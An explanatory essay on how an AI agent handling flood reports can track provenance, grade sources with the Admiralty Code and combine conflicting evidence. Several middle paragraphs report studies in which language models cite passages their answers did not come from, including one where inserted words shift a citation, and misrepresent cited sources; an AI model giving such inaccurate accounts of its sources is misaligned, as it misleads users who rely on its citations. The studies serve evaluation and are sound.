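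A further limit for an agent is that the operations only combine supporting evidence, so a road database entry that lists the bridge as open can't be included in the polynomial for "bridge closed". The agent would need a second polynomial for "bridge open" and a rule for comparing the two. Another limit is that a language model's reasoning, unlike a database query, doesn't determine exactly which inputs are alternatives and which are necessary. The developer has to build that structure into the agent's steps or rely on somebody's judgement of it.

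### Leaving one source out

The same polynomial shows how much a conclusion depends on any single source. The agent sets that source's variable to 0 and calculates again.

| Input removed | Expression left | Trust in "bridge closed" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | c + p·t | 0.6 |
| Camera | p·t | 0.6 |
| Police log | c | 0.3 |
| Transcription | c | 0.3 |
| Camera and police log | None | 0 |

A result of 0 means the claim has no support left, not that the bridge is open. The table shows that the duty officer should worry more about an error in the log or its transcription than about the camera.

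*Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for tests of this kind. In its fictional example, analysts have concluded that a cargo ship called the *Lady Ada* was in the United States. Three sources support the conclusion: the position the ship broadcast, an article in a shipping newspaper and a Twitter post. If a user switches off everything the ship reported about itself, the article and the post still support the conclusion. If the user also switches off the program that picks out names in text, no support remains, because both the article and the post went through that program. Sources that look separate can thus share a processing step, which is a reason to include steps such as transcription in the polynomial.

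The test's reliability depends on the record. Friedman and colleagues assume that every program logs its work correctly, completely and at the right level of detail, and they warn that the results could otherwise be misleading. If the local news site took its story from the police log and the agent didn't record that, the test would still wrongly count the news article as support after the log was removed.

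When no such record exists, developers can rerun the language model without one document and see whether its answer changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for this as the probability of the claim with the document minus its probability without it. This test can miss a document's influence when sources overlap. If both the police log and the camera show a closure, the model may write "closed" with either one missing, and each will seem to have had no influence.

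*Cited but Unused* (2026) measured how well such tests identify where a claim came from. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version that removed 64 random combinations of text for each claim scored 0.507 on the one model reported. The suggested explanation is that the model can still produce the same answer from its other sources or from memory. A polynomial avoids part of this problem because it records both routes even when neither is necessary.

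The agent can turn the record into a short statement for its reader. ICD 206 strongly encourages analysts to include one that describes their sources' strengths and weaknesses, names the sources most important to the main judgements and notes where sources agree or conflict. ODNI also distinguishes sources that a judgement depends on from background reading, which it does not want analysts to list just to show how much they looked at. The flood agent might write: "The bridge is closed, according mainly to a police log entry from 14:10, transcribed from handwriting. The traffic camera agrees but is blurred. The road database listed the bridge as open at 09:40." The duty officer can read this in a few seconds and knows which page to ask for.

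### Citations that a model writes

Many AI tools already put citations in their answers, but the model usually writes these as it writes the rest of the answer, by predicting text. Wang and colleagues call such a link "declared", because the only evidence for it is the agent's own report, and rank it as the weakest kind. Checking the cited page afterwards helps only partly. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that this check establishes whether the source could support the claim, but not whether the source caused the model to make it.

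Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a passage that its answer did not come from. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages and had it answer questions with a citation after every sentence. Then they copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

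The citation moved to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did not cite more faithfully, though the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Larger models may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that a correct answer can have a real, relevant-looking citation to the wrong source.

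For *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues asked ten commercial models with web search from five providers 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, covering subjects such as medicine, law and programming. They downloaded the cited pages and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge 761,495 citations. It rated 30.6% as misrepresenting the source and 27.1% as using an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Depending on the model, between 71.3% and 96.1% of responses had at least one flawed citation.

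The two faults tended to occur in different models. GPT-5 rarely chose unsuitable sources (8.0%) but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of its citations, while a Claude Haiku model misrepresented only 12.3% but chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time. An agent that checked only whether its sources were reputable would therefore miss many errors. Between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that no longer existed, which is a reason to save the exact passage when the agent receives it.

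The judge agreed well with human reviewers on samples, but the exact rates are less certain. Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the distinct pages. They consider their figures lower bounds because the missing pages included many forums, which they expect to be worse. That argument is stronger for unsuitable sources than for misrepresentation, since an incomplete download could make an accurate citation look false. Providers have also released newer models since the study.

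The flood agent's software can attach an identifier to each claim at extraction and use the stored record to supply the citation in the final report, so the model doesn't have to generate citations itself. The model would then supply only the wording, which a person or a second program could compare with the saved passage.

Developers have no standard way to test whether such a record is correct from beginning to end. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, catalogued benchmarks in 25 entries, and found no benchmark that covers the whole chain of evidence, tools, memory, safety and error recovery. Citation benchmarks compare final answers with sources but don't cover the steps in between. The two memory benchmarks in the catalogue don't test whether an agent can trace a stored item to its source. Wang and colleagues started from fifteen works and followed their citations, so they may have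 missed some benchmarks.

Building a complete one would be difficult. Testers need a second, exhaustive record of the same run to measure what the first leaves out. They also have to agree on the right answer, and Wang and colleagues note that annotators may disagree about whether a result depends on a passage that was present but unnecessary. The blurred camera picture is an example because it agreed with the police log, but removing it would not have changed the result.

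## Grading the source and the report separately

A good record can show that a reading of 2.9 metres came from the bridge gauge at 15:00, but the agent still has to judge how far to believe the reading. Intelligence services face the same problem with informants and intercepted messages. Many of them use the Admiralty Code, which the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. An officer gives each report a letter for the source's reliability, meaning how often the source has been right, and a number for the report's credibility, meaning how likely it is to be true. The officer judges the two independently.

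The wording varies between manuals, but the grades mean roughly this:

| Letter | Source | Number | Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, and a perfect record | 1 | Confirmed: other independent sources agree |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, and right most of the time | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, but has been right before | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, reasonably logical, and agrees with some other information |
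| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, but has been right before | 4 | Doubtful: possible but not logical, with no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: not logical, and other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Officers are supposed to grade the source and the report independently. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) lists this as one of the doctrine's two recommendations. The other is to keep facts separate from interpretations. Three reports from the flood show what the rule is for.

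| Report | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge gauge, 15:00: the water is at 2.9 metres | A5 | The gauge has been accurate for years, but the upstream gauge, the camera and several callers all suggest a higher, rising river |
| First-time caller, 14:20: the police have closed the bridge | F1 | The agent knows nothing about the caller, but the police log and the camera both show a closure |
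| First-time caller, 14:50: there was a loud crack under the bridge | F6 | The agent knows nothing about the caller, and no other feed covers the state of the structure |

A single score would average the gauge's excellent record with its implausible reading, and look like a mediocre report from a mediocre source. The code records both facts separately. If the officer let the letter influence the number, the reading might become A2, which would hide the fault. The agent would lose years of evidence about its best source on the river if one bad reading changed the letter to E.

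### Unknown is different from bad

The grades F and 6 are outside the scale, not at the bottom of it. An officer gives a source an F when there is no evidence for judging it, either because the source is new or because it has never supplied anything relevant. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces grading instructions warning that an F "does not necessarily mean that the source cannot be trusted".

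Suppose an account that has posted several fake flood photographs now says the bridge has collapsed, while the camera shows it standing. That report is E5, and the agent can set it aside. The caller's report of a crack is F6, so the agent has no reason to believe or reject it. The sensible response is to find out more, perhaps by sending an engineer. Software can easily lose this difference. If a developer stores the letters as numbers, from A = 5 down to E = 1 with F = 0, the first-time caller will rank below the known hoaxer.

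People seem to confuse the two as well. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. In one task, they saw a report's letter and estimated how likely each number was. Ten captains treated the letter as irrelevant. The other 27 thought, on average, that a report from an F source was more than twice as likely to be a 5 as a 1. That may have been true of the unknown sources they had met, but the definition of F doesn't support it.

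Samet objects to the "unknown" grades, F and 6, because they let analysts avoid a difficult evaluation. A developer could limit this by having the software allow an F only when the agent's stored history contains too few checked reports from the source.

### How officers assign and read the grades

The independence rule is hard to follow. Samet describes an Army field exercise in which Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) examined the grades on incoming reports. Fewer than half the reports had any grades. Of those that did, 87% had one of the six matching codes (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 and F6), and 74% had B2. The code has 36 possible values, but with so many reports graded B2, it did little to distinguish one report from another.

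Some of that clustering could have occurred even if officers judged the two separately, since B2 would be common if most sources in the exercise were usually reliable and most of their reports were probably true. But the two grades were also correlated, and later research suggests that officers use the letter as a cue for the number and not the other way round. In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared grades from officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The officers differed from the school about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% on credibility, so credibility seems much harder to grade.

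Reading the grades causes different problems. Samet gave the captains pairs of reports, each predicting an enemy attack on a different camp, and asked which attack was more likely. In every pair, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number, as with A3 and C1. The captains followed the better number in 72% of their choices, and in 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. They also estimated the probability that a report with each code was true. These are some of the averages:

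| Source | Credibility 1 | Credibility 3 | Credibility 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 96% | 74% | 38% |
| C | 87% | 60% | 25% |
| E | 75% | 40% | 14% |

Lowering the letter by two grades had about the same effect as lowering the number by one. That makes sense for E1, because if other sources have confirmed a report, it hardly matters that an unreliable source also made it.

The captains largely agreed on the order of the codes, with an average correlation of 0.89 between their rankings. They disagreed much more about what each grade meant. Their estimates ranged from 40% to 80% for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true", so an officer who writes C3 can't know what probability the reader will take from it. Individual officers could also be inconsistent. When researchers compared each officer's choices between two reports with the probabilities that officer had given, about a third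 of the comparisons were contradictory or ambiguous.

Two-thirds of the captains said they couldn't really judge reliability and credibility independently, and Samet thinks the rule that they should is mistaken. If a source has been right 90% of the time and nothing else is known about its latest report, the best estimate is that the report has a 90% chance of being true. The letter grade for the source should therefore affect the number grade for the report.

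Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the number means. If it is the probability that the report is true given everything the officer knows, it has to reflect the source's record. If it measures how well the report fits the other information, an officer can assign it without knowing the source. The detailed definitions mostly concern fit, but labels such as "probably true" sound like overall probabilities. Because the code is ambiguous about the meaning, which matters most for independence, the designer of a machine label has to choose one meaning and state it.

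Two more recent experiments tested whether the answer also depends on the question asked. Participants were 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) in the first and 175 Canadian and American members of the public in the second. They saw only codes, without any reports. The codes combined high, medium and low reliability (A, C and E) with high, medium and low credibility (1, 3 and 5), so the two ratings matched in some codes and conflicted in others. Each participant rated A1, A5, E1 and E5, plus either the pair A3 and C1 or the pair C5 and E3. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to estimate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

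Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings on every question, and the number made more difference when the source was reliable. But preferences between A5 (a good source with a poor report) and E1 (a poor source with a good report) depended on the question. The analysts thought E1 was slightly more likely to be accurate and A5 was more trustworthy, and they showed no clear preference on informativeness or use. Members of the public also rated A5 as more trustworthy but had no clear preference on the other three questions.

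Participants were asked how trustworthy the information was, yet they gave more weight to the source. That is a good reason not to give a machine label a single "trust" field, because different readers could take it to mean different things. Samet's captains had favoured E1 over A5 much more strongly when judging truth, perhaps because they were thinking about a possible attack rather than a bare code.

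The researchers also asked most of the questions twice to measure consistency. Earlier experiments with 57 participants had suggested that people read matching codes, such as A1 and E5, more consistently than conflicting ones, such as A5 and E1. If so, people would read an agent's most important warnings, such as the A5 for the jammed gauge, least reliably. The new experiments did not support this. In both, people read partly matching codes, such as A3, most consistently, and the analysts read matching codes least consistently.

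Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers scored consistency. The earlier method tended to give smaller errors for judgements near 0 or 100, which is where people put A1 and E5. The new method slightly penalises extreme judgements, and it produced the new pattern when the researchers applied it to the old data. A fairer comparison uses C3, a matching code that people rate near the middle of the scale, as they do A5 and E1. In the old data, people read C3 more consistently than E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 could have been due to chance, so the question is still open.

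### Repairing the code or replacing it

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that methods of this kind hide the subjectivity in an analyst's judgement instead of guiding it. They would replace rigid, all-purpose methods with flexible guidelines suited to the context. Their suggestions include numerical probabilities and a list of questions for analysts to ask about each piece of information.

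Explicit questions might help because each letter combines authenticity, trustworthiness, competence and past performance. An honest resident who often misjudges the water level could therefore get the same D as a skilled liar. The agent should treat them differently, since the resident's errors are probably accidental and the liar will choose when to deceive. One proposed replacement has only three grades for sources (honest, imprecise or dishonest) and three for content (true, indeterminate or false), which would at least distinguish the resident from the liar.

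Samet suggested replacing both grades with one probability that the report is true, based partly on the source's record. The intelligence service would still keep that record, possibly with separate figures for different kinds of information. Computers can calculate with probabilities, and "70%" means the same in every language. But the probabilities are useful only if about 70% of the reports that analysts grade at 70% turn out to be true, and Samet expected this to be difficult.

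A single probability would also remove information the flood agent needs. Samet's captains gave A5 an average of 38% and E3 an average of 40%. But A5 suggests that a good instrument has failed and somebody should inspect it, while E3 means only that an unreliable source has reported something possible. Adding a probability to the two grades would keep this difference.

The case for keeping a simple code is that an officer can write it in seconds and most readers will agree on whether one code is better than another. *Source Reliability*, a field manual for cyber threat investigators, notes that the code is also already included as a standard set of tags in MISP, a platform for sharing threat information. The manual treats the code as a prompt to review the evidence rather than as mathematics. The experiments cast less doubt on that use than on calculating with the letters.

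More detailed criteria may not produce agreement by themselves. In their follow-up, Baker and Mace gave officers a flow diagram that broke the grading into simple questions, and the grades did not improve. Researchers found a similar problem with the US standards for judging whole analytic reports, which followed the 11 September attacks and the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. After a two-hour training session, 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They used eight criteria, each with a detailed description of what counted as poor or excellent.

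The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.4 is poor. A single rater's scores reached only 0.37, but averaging raised this to 0.50 with two raters, 0.61 with three and 0.90 with all 15. The researchers recommended using at least three raters. Raters applied the criterion on visual information very inconsistently, and dropping it raised the figure for three raters to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of raters would have. Removing a bad criterion may therefore be cheaper than hiring more people.

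These raters judged the quality of reasoning, so the figures don't apply directly to source grades, and raters can agree and still be wrong. Averaging three runs of one model may also remove less error than averaging three people's grades. Averaging cancels errors that differ between raters, but runs of one model share the same training and probably many of the same errors.

### From a two-character code to a machine label

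Developers already have tools for getting AI agents to assign these grades. One is SkillsMP's *admiralty-system*, an instruction file for applying the NATO code when, for example, a user shares a forum post about stolen data. It shows that people want such grades, but it isn't evidence that the grades are accurate.

Tests of language models have mostly asked them to rate news outlets, which is like assigning the letter without the number. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared models' ratings of 2,302 outlets with those of professional rating agencies, to see whether the models use similar principles. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (2026) had three models rate 47 American and German outlets and found consistently high agreement with experts and weaker agreement with public opinion. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and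 Menczer (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They found that larger models more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, which is the correct use of F.

We can infer little about the flood agent's grades from these results. A model's training data may include a great deal about a national newspaper, but it includes nothing about the bridge gauge or a first-time caller. Rating outlets also can't show whether a model grades the source and the report separately. A direct test would give the model the same report from a good source and a poor one, with the same supporting evidence, and check that only the source's letter grade changed.

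Two features of the code carry over easily to a machine label, which can have separate fields for reliability and credibility, and an explicit value for "unknown" in each. It should also have a written basis for each grade. B2 without a reason can't be checked, and another agent can't correct it when new evidence arrives. For the gauge, the label might look like this:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
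| Source reliability, water level | A: correct in 1,196 of the last 1,200 checked readings |
| Source reliability, road closures | F: no reports |
| Credibility | 5: the upstream gauge, the camera and three callers suggest a higher level |
| Probability that the reading is correct | 4% |
| Graded | 15:02, by the agent, with links to the evidence |

Software should fill in as much of the basis as it can, because models are poor at identifying why a source deserves belief. Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* (2026) tested 13 models on 646 source attributions in 43 news articles. All of them did well at naming the source and its type, but the best model scored only 56% on the source's justification, meaning the grounds for using it. Software can count how often the gauge has been right, for example, without using a model.

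The code's letter describes a source as a whole, but the gauge is excellent on water level and has no record on road closures, so the label needs a separate grade for each kind of claim, following Samet's suggestion of separate figures. A computer can also store the number of correct reports instead of a phrase like "usually reliable", since Samet's captains disagreed about what such phrases mean. The 4% is a judgement, and the agent would have to compare such figures with later outcomes before anyone relied on them.

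The code has no grade for authority, because human officers decide for themselves what to do with a report. The agent's label needs a separate field for authority, and even a grade of A1 should not determine its value.

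## Weighting sources that disagree

A label grades one source or one report at a time. When the police log lists the bridge as closed and a resident posts that it is open, the agent also needs a rule for combining the two claims. The main rules need different inputs and fail in different ways, but their basic forms all assume that sources make errors independently. Sources that copy each other violate that assumption, so the worked examples below assume that no source copies another.

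### Updating a probability

For a yes-or-no claim, Bayes' rule uses three numbers: the probability of the claim before the report arrives (the prior), how often the source makes such a report when the claim is true, and how often it does so when the claim is false. Suppose 10% of the county's bridges are closed on a day like this, and a caller reports a closure for 90% of closed bridges and 20% of open ones. Out of 1,000 bridges, the caller would report 90 of the 100 closed ones and 180 of the 900 open ones as closed. Only 90 of those 270 reports would be correct, so a single report raises the probability of a closure from 10% to 33%.

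Only the ratio of the two rates matters. Statisticians call it the likelihood ratio, and here it is 90/20 = 4.5. The agent multiplies the odds by it, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2. If software watching the traffic camera flags 80% of closures and 10% of open bridges, its ratio is 8, and a flag would raise the odds further, to 4 to 1, or 80%. The absence of a report is also evidence. If a caller who would normally report a closure doesn't, the ratio is 10/80, and the original 10% falls to about 1.4%.

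The same arithmetic shows how many weak sources it takes to outvote a strong one. If a source is right with probability r on a question with two possible answers, its vote should have a weight of ln(r/(1 − r)). The weight is 2.2 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one that is right 60% of the time, so it takes six of the weaker sources to outvote the stronger one. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight because its claims are evidence for the opposite.

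The rates are hard to find. If callers raised false alarms in 5% of cases instead of 20%, the probability after the first report would have been 67%, and few emergency offices could say which figure is right. A hoaxer's past error rate is also a poor guide to the next report, since the hoaxer chooses when to lie.

### Averaging measurements

For a quantity such as the river's height, the usual rule is inverse-variance weighting. The variance is the square of a source's typical error, so a gauge that is usually within about 0.2 metres has a variance of 0.04. Each reading gets a weight of 1 divided by its variance, and the weighted average has a variance of 1 divided by the sum of the weights. If two such working gauges read 4.0 and 4.2 metres, each reading gets a weight of 25. The combined estimate is 4.1 metres with a variance of 0.02, or a typical error of about 0.14 metres. This method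 gives the smallest variance of any weighted average if the errors are independent and the stated variances are correct.

A jammed gauge can throw off a weighted average without widening its margin of error. Suppose the agent weights each source by the inverse of its variance. It gives the bridge gauge a variance of 0.01, because that gauge has been excellent for years, and gives an estimate of 4.2 metres from the upstream gauge a variance of 0.04. If the bridge gauge is stuck at 2.9 metres, the weighted average is 3.16 metres, with a typical error of 0.09. That average is more than a metre too low, but its margin of error is the same as if both gauges had read 4.2, because the formula for the variance doesn't include the readings. The agent has to check for disagreement separately, with an outlier test, or use a median.

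### Estimating reliability from the disagreements

Both rules require knowing in advance how reliable each source is. Truth discovery methods estimate the sources' reliability and the true answers together, without any known answers to check against. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015), these methods share the principle that a source that often provides true information is rated highly reliable, and information from reliable sources is more likely to be accepted as true. Each estimate depends on the other, so the software starts with a guess and updates them in turn until they stop changing.

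Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians. Two sources give Kenya for Barack Obama, and truth discovery is supposed to choose the third source's answer, Hawaii. But the answers about these six politicians aren't enough to produce that result. The source that gives Hawaii agrees with the others exactly as often as one of the sources that give Kenya, so a method using only these answers would trust those two equally, and the remaining source would normally make it choose Kenya. A correct minority can win only if the answers to other questions show which sources are more reliable.

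They do in the next example. After the flood, the agent compiles a list of when four roads closed.

| Source | Mill Lane | Station Road | Ford Street | Town bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police log | 12:00 | 12:30 | 13:00 | 14:10 |
| Road database | 12:00 | 12:30 | 13:00 | 14:10 |
| News site | 12:00 | 12:10 | 13:20 | 13:50 |
| Caller | 11:40 | 12:30 | 13:40 | 13:50 |
| Social account | 12:20 | 12:50 | 13:00 | 13:50 |

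A majority vote would put the bridge's closure at 13:50. TruthFinder, an early and widely used truth discovery method, instead weights each claim by its sources' trust. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) gives a source's trust T as the average confidence of its claims, and a claim's score as the sum of −ln(1 − T) over the sources that make it. In the simplest version, a claim's confidence is 1 minus the product of its sources' (1 − T) terms. This example omits TruthFinder's adjustments for similar values and dependent sources.

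Suppose every source starts with a trust of 0.5. A claim with one supporter then has a confidence of 0.5, a claim with two has 0.75, and a claim with three has 0.875. The police log's four claims average (0.875 + 0.875 + 0.875 + 0.75)/4 = 0.84. The news site's four claims average (0.875 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.875)/4 = 0.69. The second round repeats the calculation with these averages as the new trust values.

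| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in 14:10 | | 0.750 | 0.976 |
| Confidence in 13:50 | | 0.875 | 0.970 |
| Trust in the police log and road database | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Trust in each of the other three | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The two better sources overtake the other three in round 2, and the gap between the claims' scores widens in round 3. The confidences are useful only for ranking, though, because two contradictory times can't both have a 97% chance of being right.

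If the last three sources coordinate and give the same false time for every road, their claims have a confidence of 0.875 in round 1, against 0.75 for the true times. In round 2, the confidence rises to 0.998 for the false times and 0.938 for the true ones. In both rounds, each source's trust value equals the confidence of its claims. The agent gets all four times wrong, as it would with a majority vote. But truth discovery also leaves the agent with a record in which the police log is one of its two least reliable sources. The agent may use that record on the next question, when the coordinated sources might not be in the majority.

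*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) found the same failure among 13 AI agents built on five open models. The six agents that used Llama 3.2 were the weakest on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, answering 43% to 49% of questions correctly. The four that used Qwen2.5 scored 76% to 83%. On 160 questions, a majority vote was right 62.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% for TruthFinder and 50.0% for Dawid–Skene, a statistical method from research on human annotators. Only Dawid–Skene was significantly less accurate than the majority vote. It matched the most common answer among the Llama agents on 98.8% of the questions, and it ranked the agents' reliability in roughly the reverse order of their actual accuracy.

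Dawid–Skene worked on simulated agents that made independent errors, beating a majority vote by 99.2% to 97.8%. It went wrong with the real agents because the Llama agents tended to make the same mistakes, although none intended to deceive.

Checking sources against a few known answers is an easy safeguard. Berti-Equille used 20 labelled questions to choose the single best agent, which scored 80.5% on the MMLU sample, higher than any method of combining the answers. The agents were small by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to newer models. The flood agent could still use this approach if a person checked 20 past road closures against official records.

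Truth discovery is also awkward to run live. It recalculates its results from the whole table of claims, whereas an agent's memory has to accept or reject each new entry as it arrives, as *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out. The flood agent could run truth discovery overnight and use the resulting reliabilities as fixed weights the next day.

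### Leaving some belief uncommitted

A probability of 50% can mean that strong evidence on both sides balances or that there is no evidence at all. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. Arthur Dempster introduced the underlying ideas in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed them in a 1976 book. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) traces the simplest case to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop. In this case, a witness's testimony justifies a belief of p in a claim and leaves the remaining 1 − p uncommitted. When two independent witnesses agree, their uncommitted parts multiply. Shafer calls −log(1 − p) the weight of evidence, which has the same form as TruthFinder's score.

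The agent discounts each source by multiplying the source's beliefs by its reliability and moving the rest to "unknown". Suppose the police firmly state in their log that the bridge is closed, while someone firmly states in a post that it is open. The log has a reliability of 0.8 and the post has a reliability of 0.3. After discounting, the agent multiplies every part of one source's belief by every part of the other's.

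| | Post: open (0.3) | Post: unknown (0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log: closed (0.8) | Conflict: 0.24 | Closed: 0.56 |
| Log: unknown (0.2) | Open: 0.06 | Unknown: 0.14 |

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides each remaining value by their total, 0.76, which gives 0.74 for closed, 0.08 for open and 0.18 for unknown.

Discarding the conflict led to the theory's best-known controversy. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors who examine the same patient. One gives a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, and multiplying its two probabilities gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards everything else as conflict and divides by the 0.0001 that remains, so the tumour ends up with a belief of 1, even though both doctors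 thought it very unlikely. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory, notes that the answer stays the same whatever small probabilities the doctors give to the tumour.

Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the problem was Zadeh's model of the situation. A doctor who gives concussion a probability of exactly zero has ruled it out, and if both doctors are completely reliable, only the tumour is left. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, shows one way to remodel the situation, by assuming that at least one of the two diagnoses is correct. The belief in "meningitis or concussion" is then 0.98, and the tumour is barely plausible. The rival theory's rule gives the same figures here, so the two sides can agree on a sensible answer while disagreeing about whether Dempster's rule or Zadeh's model caused the problem.

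Another reply is to discount the doctors' opinions, since nobody is perfectly reliable. Critics object that this is arbitrary. *DSmT*, a defence of the rival theory, asks why Haenni discounted by 20% rather than 15% or 22%, and points out that two sources can conflict without either being unreliable. Working through the numbers suggests that the exact percentage matters less than the objection implies.

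| Discount for each doctor | Tumour | Meningitis | Concussion | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.009 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.111 |

A discount of 1% is enough to remove the absurd result, and a larger discount mainly increases what stays unknown. The rule is therefore extremely sensitive to changes in the discount near zero, so an agent should never treat a source as perfect. Bayes' rule has the same weakness if the agent sets a source's error rate to zero.

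Deciding when to discount a source is harder. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) explains that the theory requires the agent to judge a source's reliability as if it did not know what the source had reported. The agent therefore can't treat the doctors' disagreement as a sign that one of them is incompetent, although most people would. The flood agent can meet this requirement by basing each source's discount on its past record. It should also store the amount of conflict that the rule discards, which was 0.24 for the bridge but 0.9999 for the doctors. It should report conflict as high as the doctors' to a person, whatever the final beliefs are.

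Applying the theory takes a lot of computation when a question has many possible answers, because a source can assign belief to any combination of them. A yes-or-no question has three combinations, and a question with ten answers has 1,023.

### Trust passed along a chain

Subjective logic applies similar ideas to networks of people or programs that rely on each other. An opinion about a claim consists of belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1, plus a base rate (a), the probability of the claim before any evidence. The overall probability is b + a·u, so the base rate has more influence when uncertainty is higher.

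Opinions are convenient for software because they can be computed directly from counts. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) gives the opinion for p pieces of supporting evidence and n against as (p, n, 2) divided by p + n + 2. The table applies this formula to four sources, counting correct reports as p and wrong ones as n.

| Source | Correct / wrong | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
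| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-time caller | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Caller with three correct reports | 3 / 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Erratic social account | 50 / 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Bridge gauge, on water level | 1,196 / 4 | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

With a base rate of 0.5, the first-time caller and the erratic account have the same overall probability but very different uncertainties. The calculation thus preserves the distinction that the Admiralty Code makes with its separate F grade.

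The rule for chains covers second-hand claims. Suppose the flood agent's opinion of the partner agency is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the partner's opinion that the bridge has reopened is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives a formula that multiplies the partner's belief and disbelief by the agent's belief in the partner. The results are 0.56 and 0.08, and the remaining 0.36 becomes uncertainty. Each extra link weakens the claim further. If the agent's belief in every link is 0.8, a claim that its original source holds with certainty has a belief of only 0.51 after three links.

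Distrust in the partner turns into uncertainty about the bridge, not into belief that the partner's claim is false. That is sensible for a careless source, although an agent using Bayes' rule could also learn from a source that is reliably wrong. Some other discounting rules are dangerous. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) examines a simple one under which, if a source is certain that a claim is false, the agent must completely disbelieve the claim too, however little it trusts the source. A hoaxer could then make the agent disbelieve a real closure by denying it with certainty.

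The chain rule requires judging how well the partner passes on other people's reports, which may differ from how well it observes things itself. The agent also has to combine opinions that reach it by different routes. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, lists separate operators for correlated and independent sources, so somebody still has to know whether the sources are correlated.

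### New sources and misleading records

All of these rules work better when a source has a track record, which a first-time caller lacks. Subjective logic can represent this as an uncertainty of 1, but the duty officer still has to decide how to respond to the crack under the bridge. The agent can use the record of similar sources instead. If first-time callers have been right about structural damage 70% of the time, it can set the base rate to 0.7 and leave the uncertainty at 1.

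However, hoaxers can exploit generous treatment of newcomers. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes sellers in online markets who ruin their reputation, leave and return under a new name. A known hoaxer has a reason to do the same if new accounts start with more trust than the hoaxer has. But if the agent trusts new accounts no more than known hoaxers, it will ignore honest first-time callers during the emergency, when many of them will be calling. Requiring a verified phone number makes new identities harder to create, but some honest witnesses won't have one.

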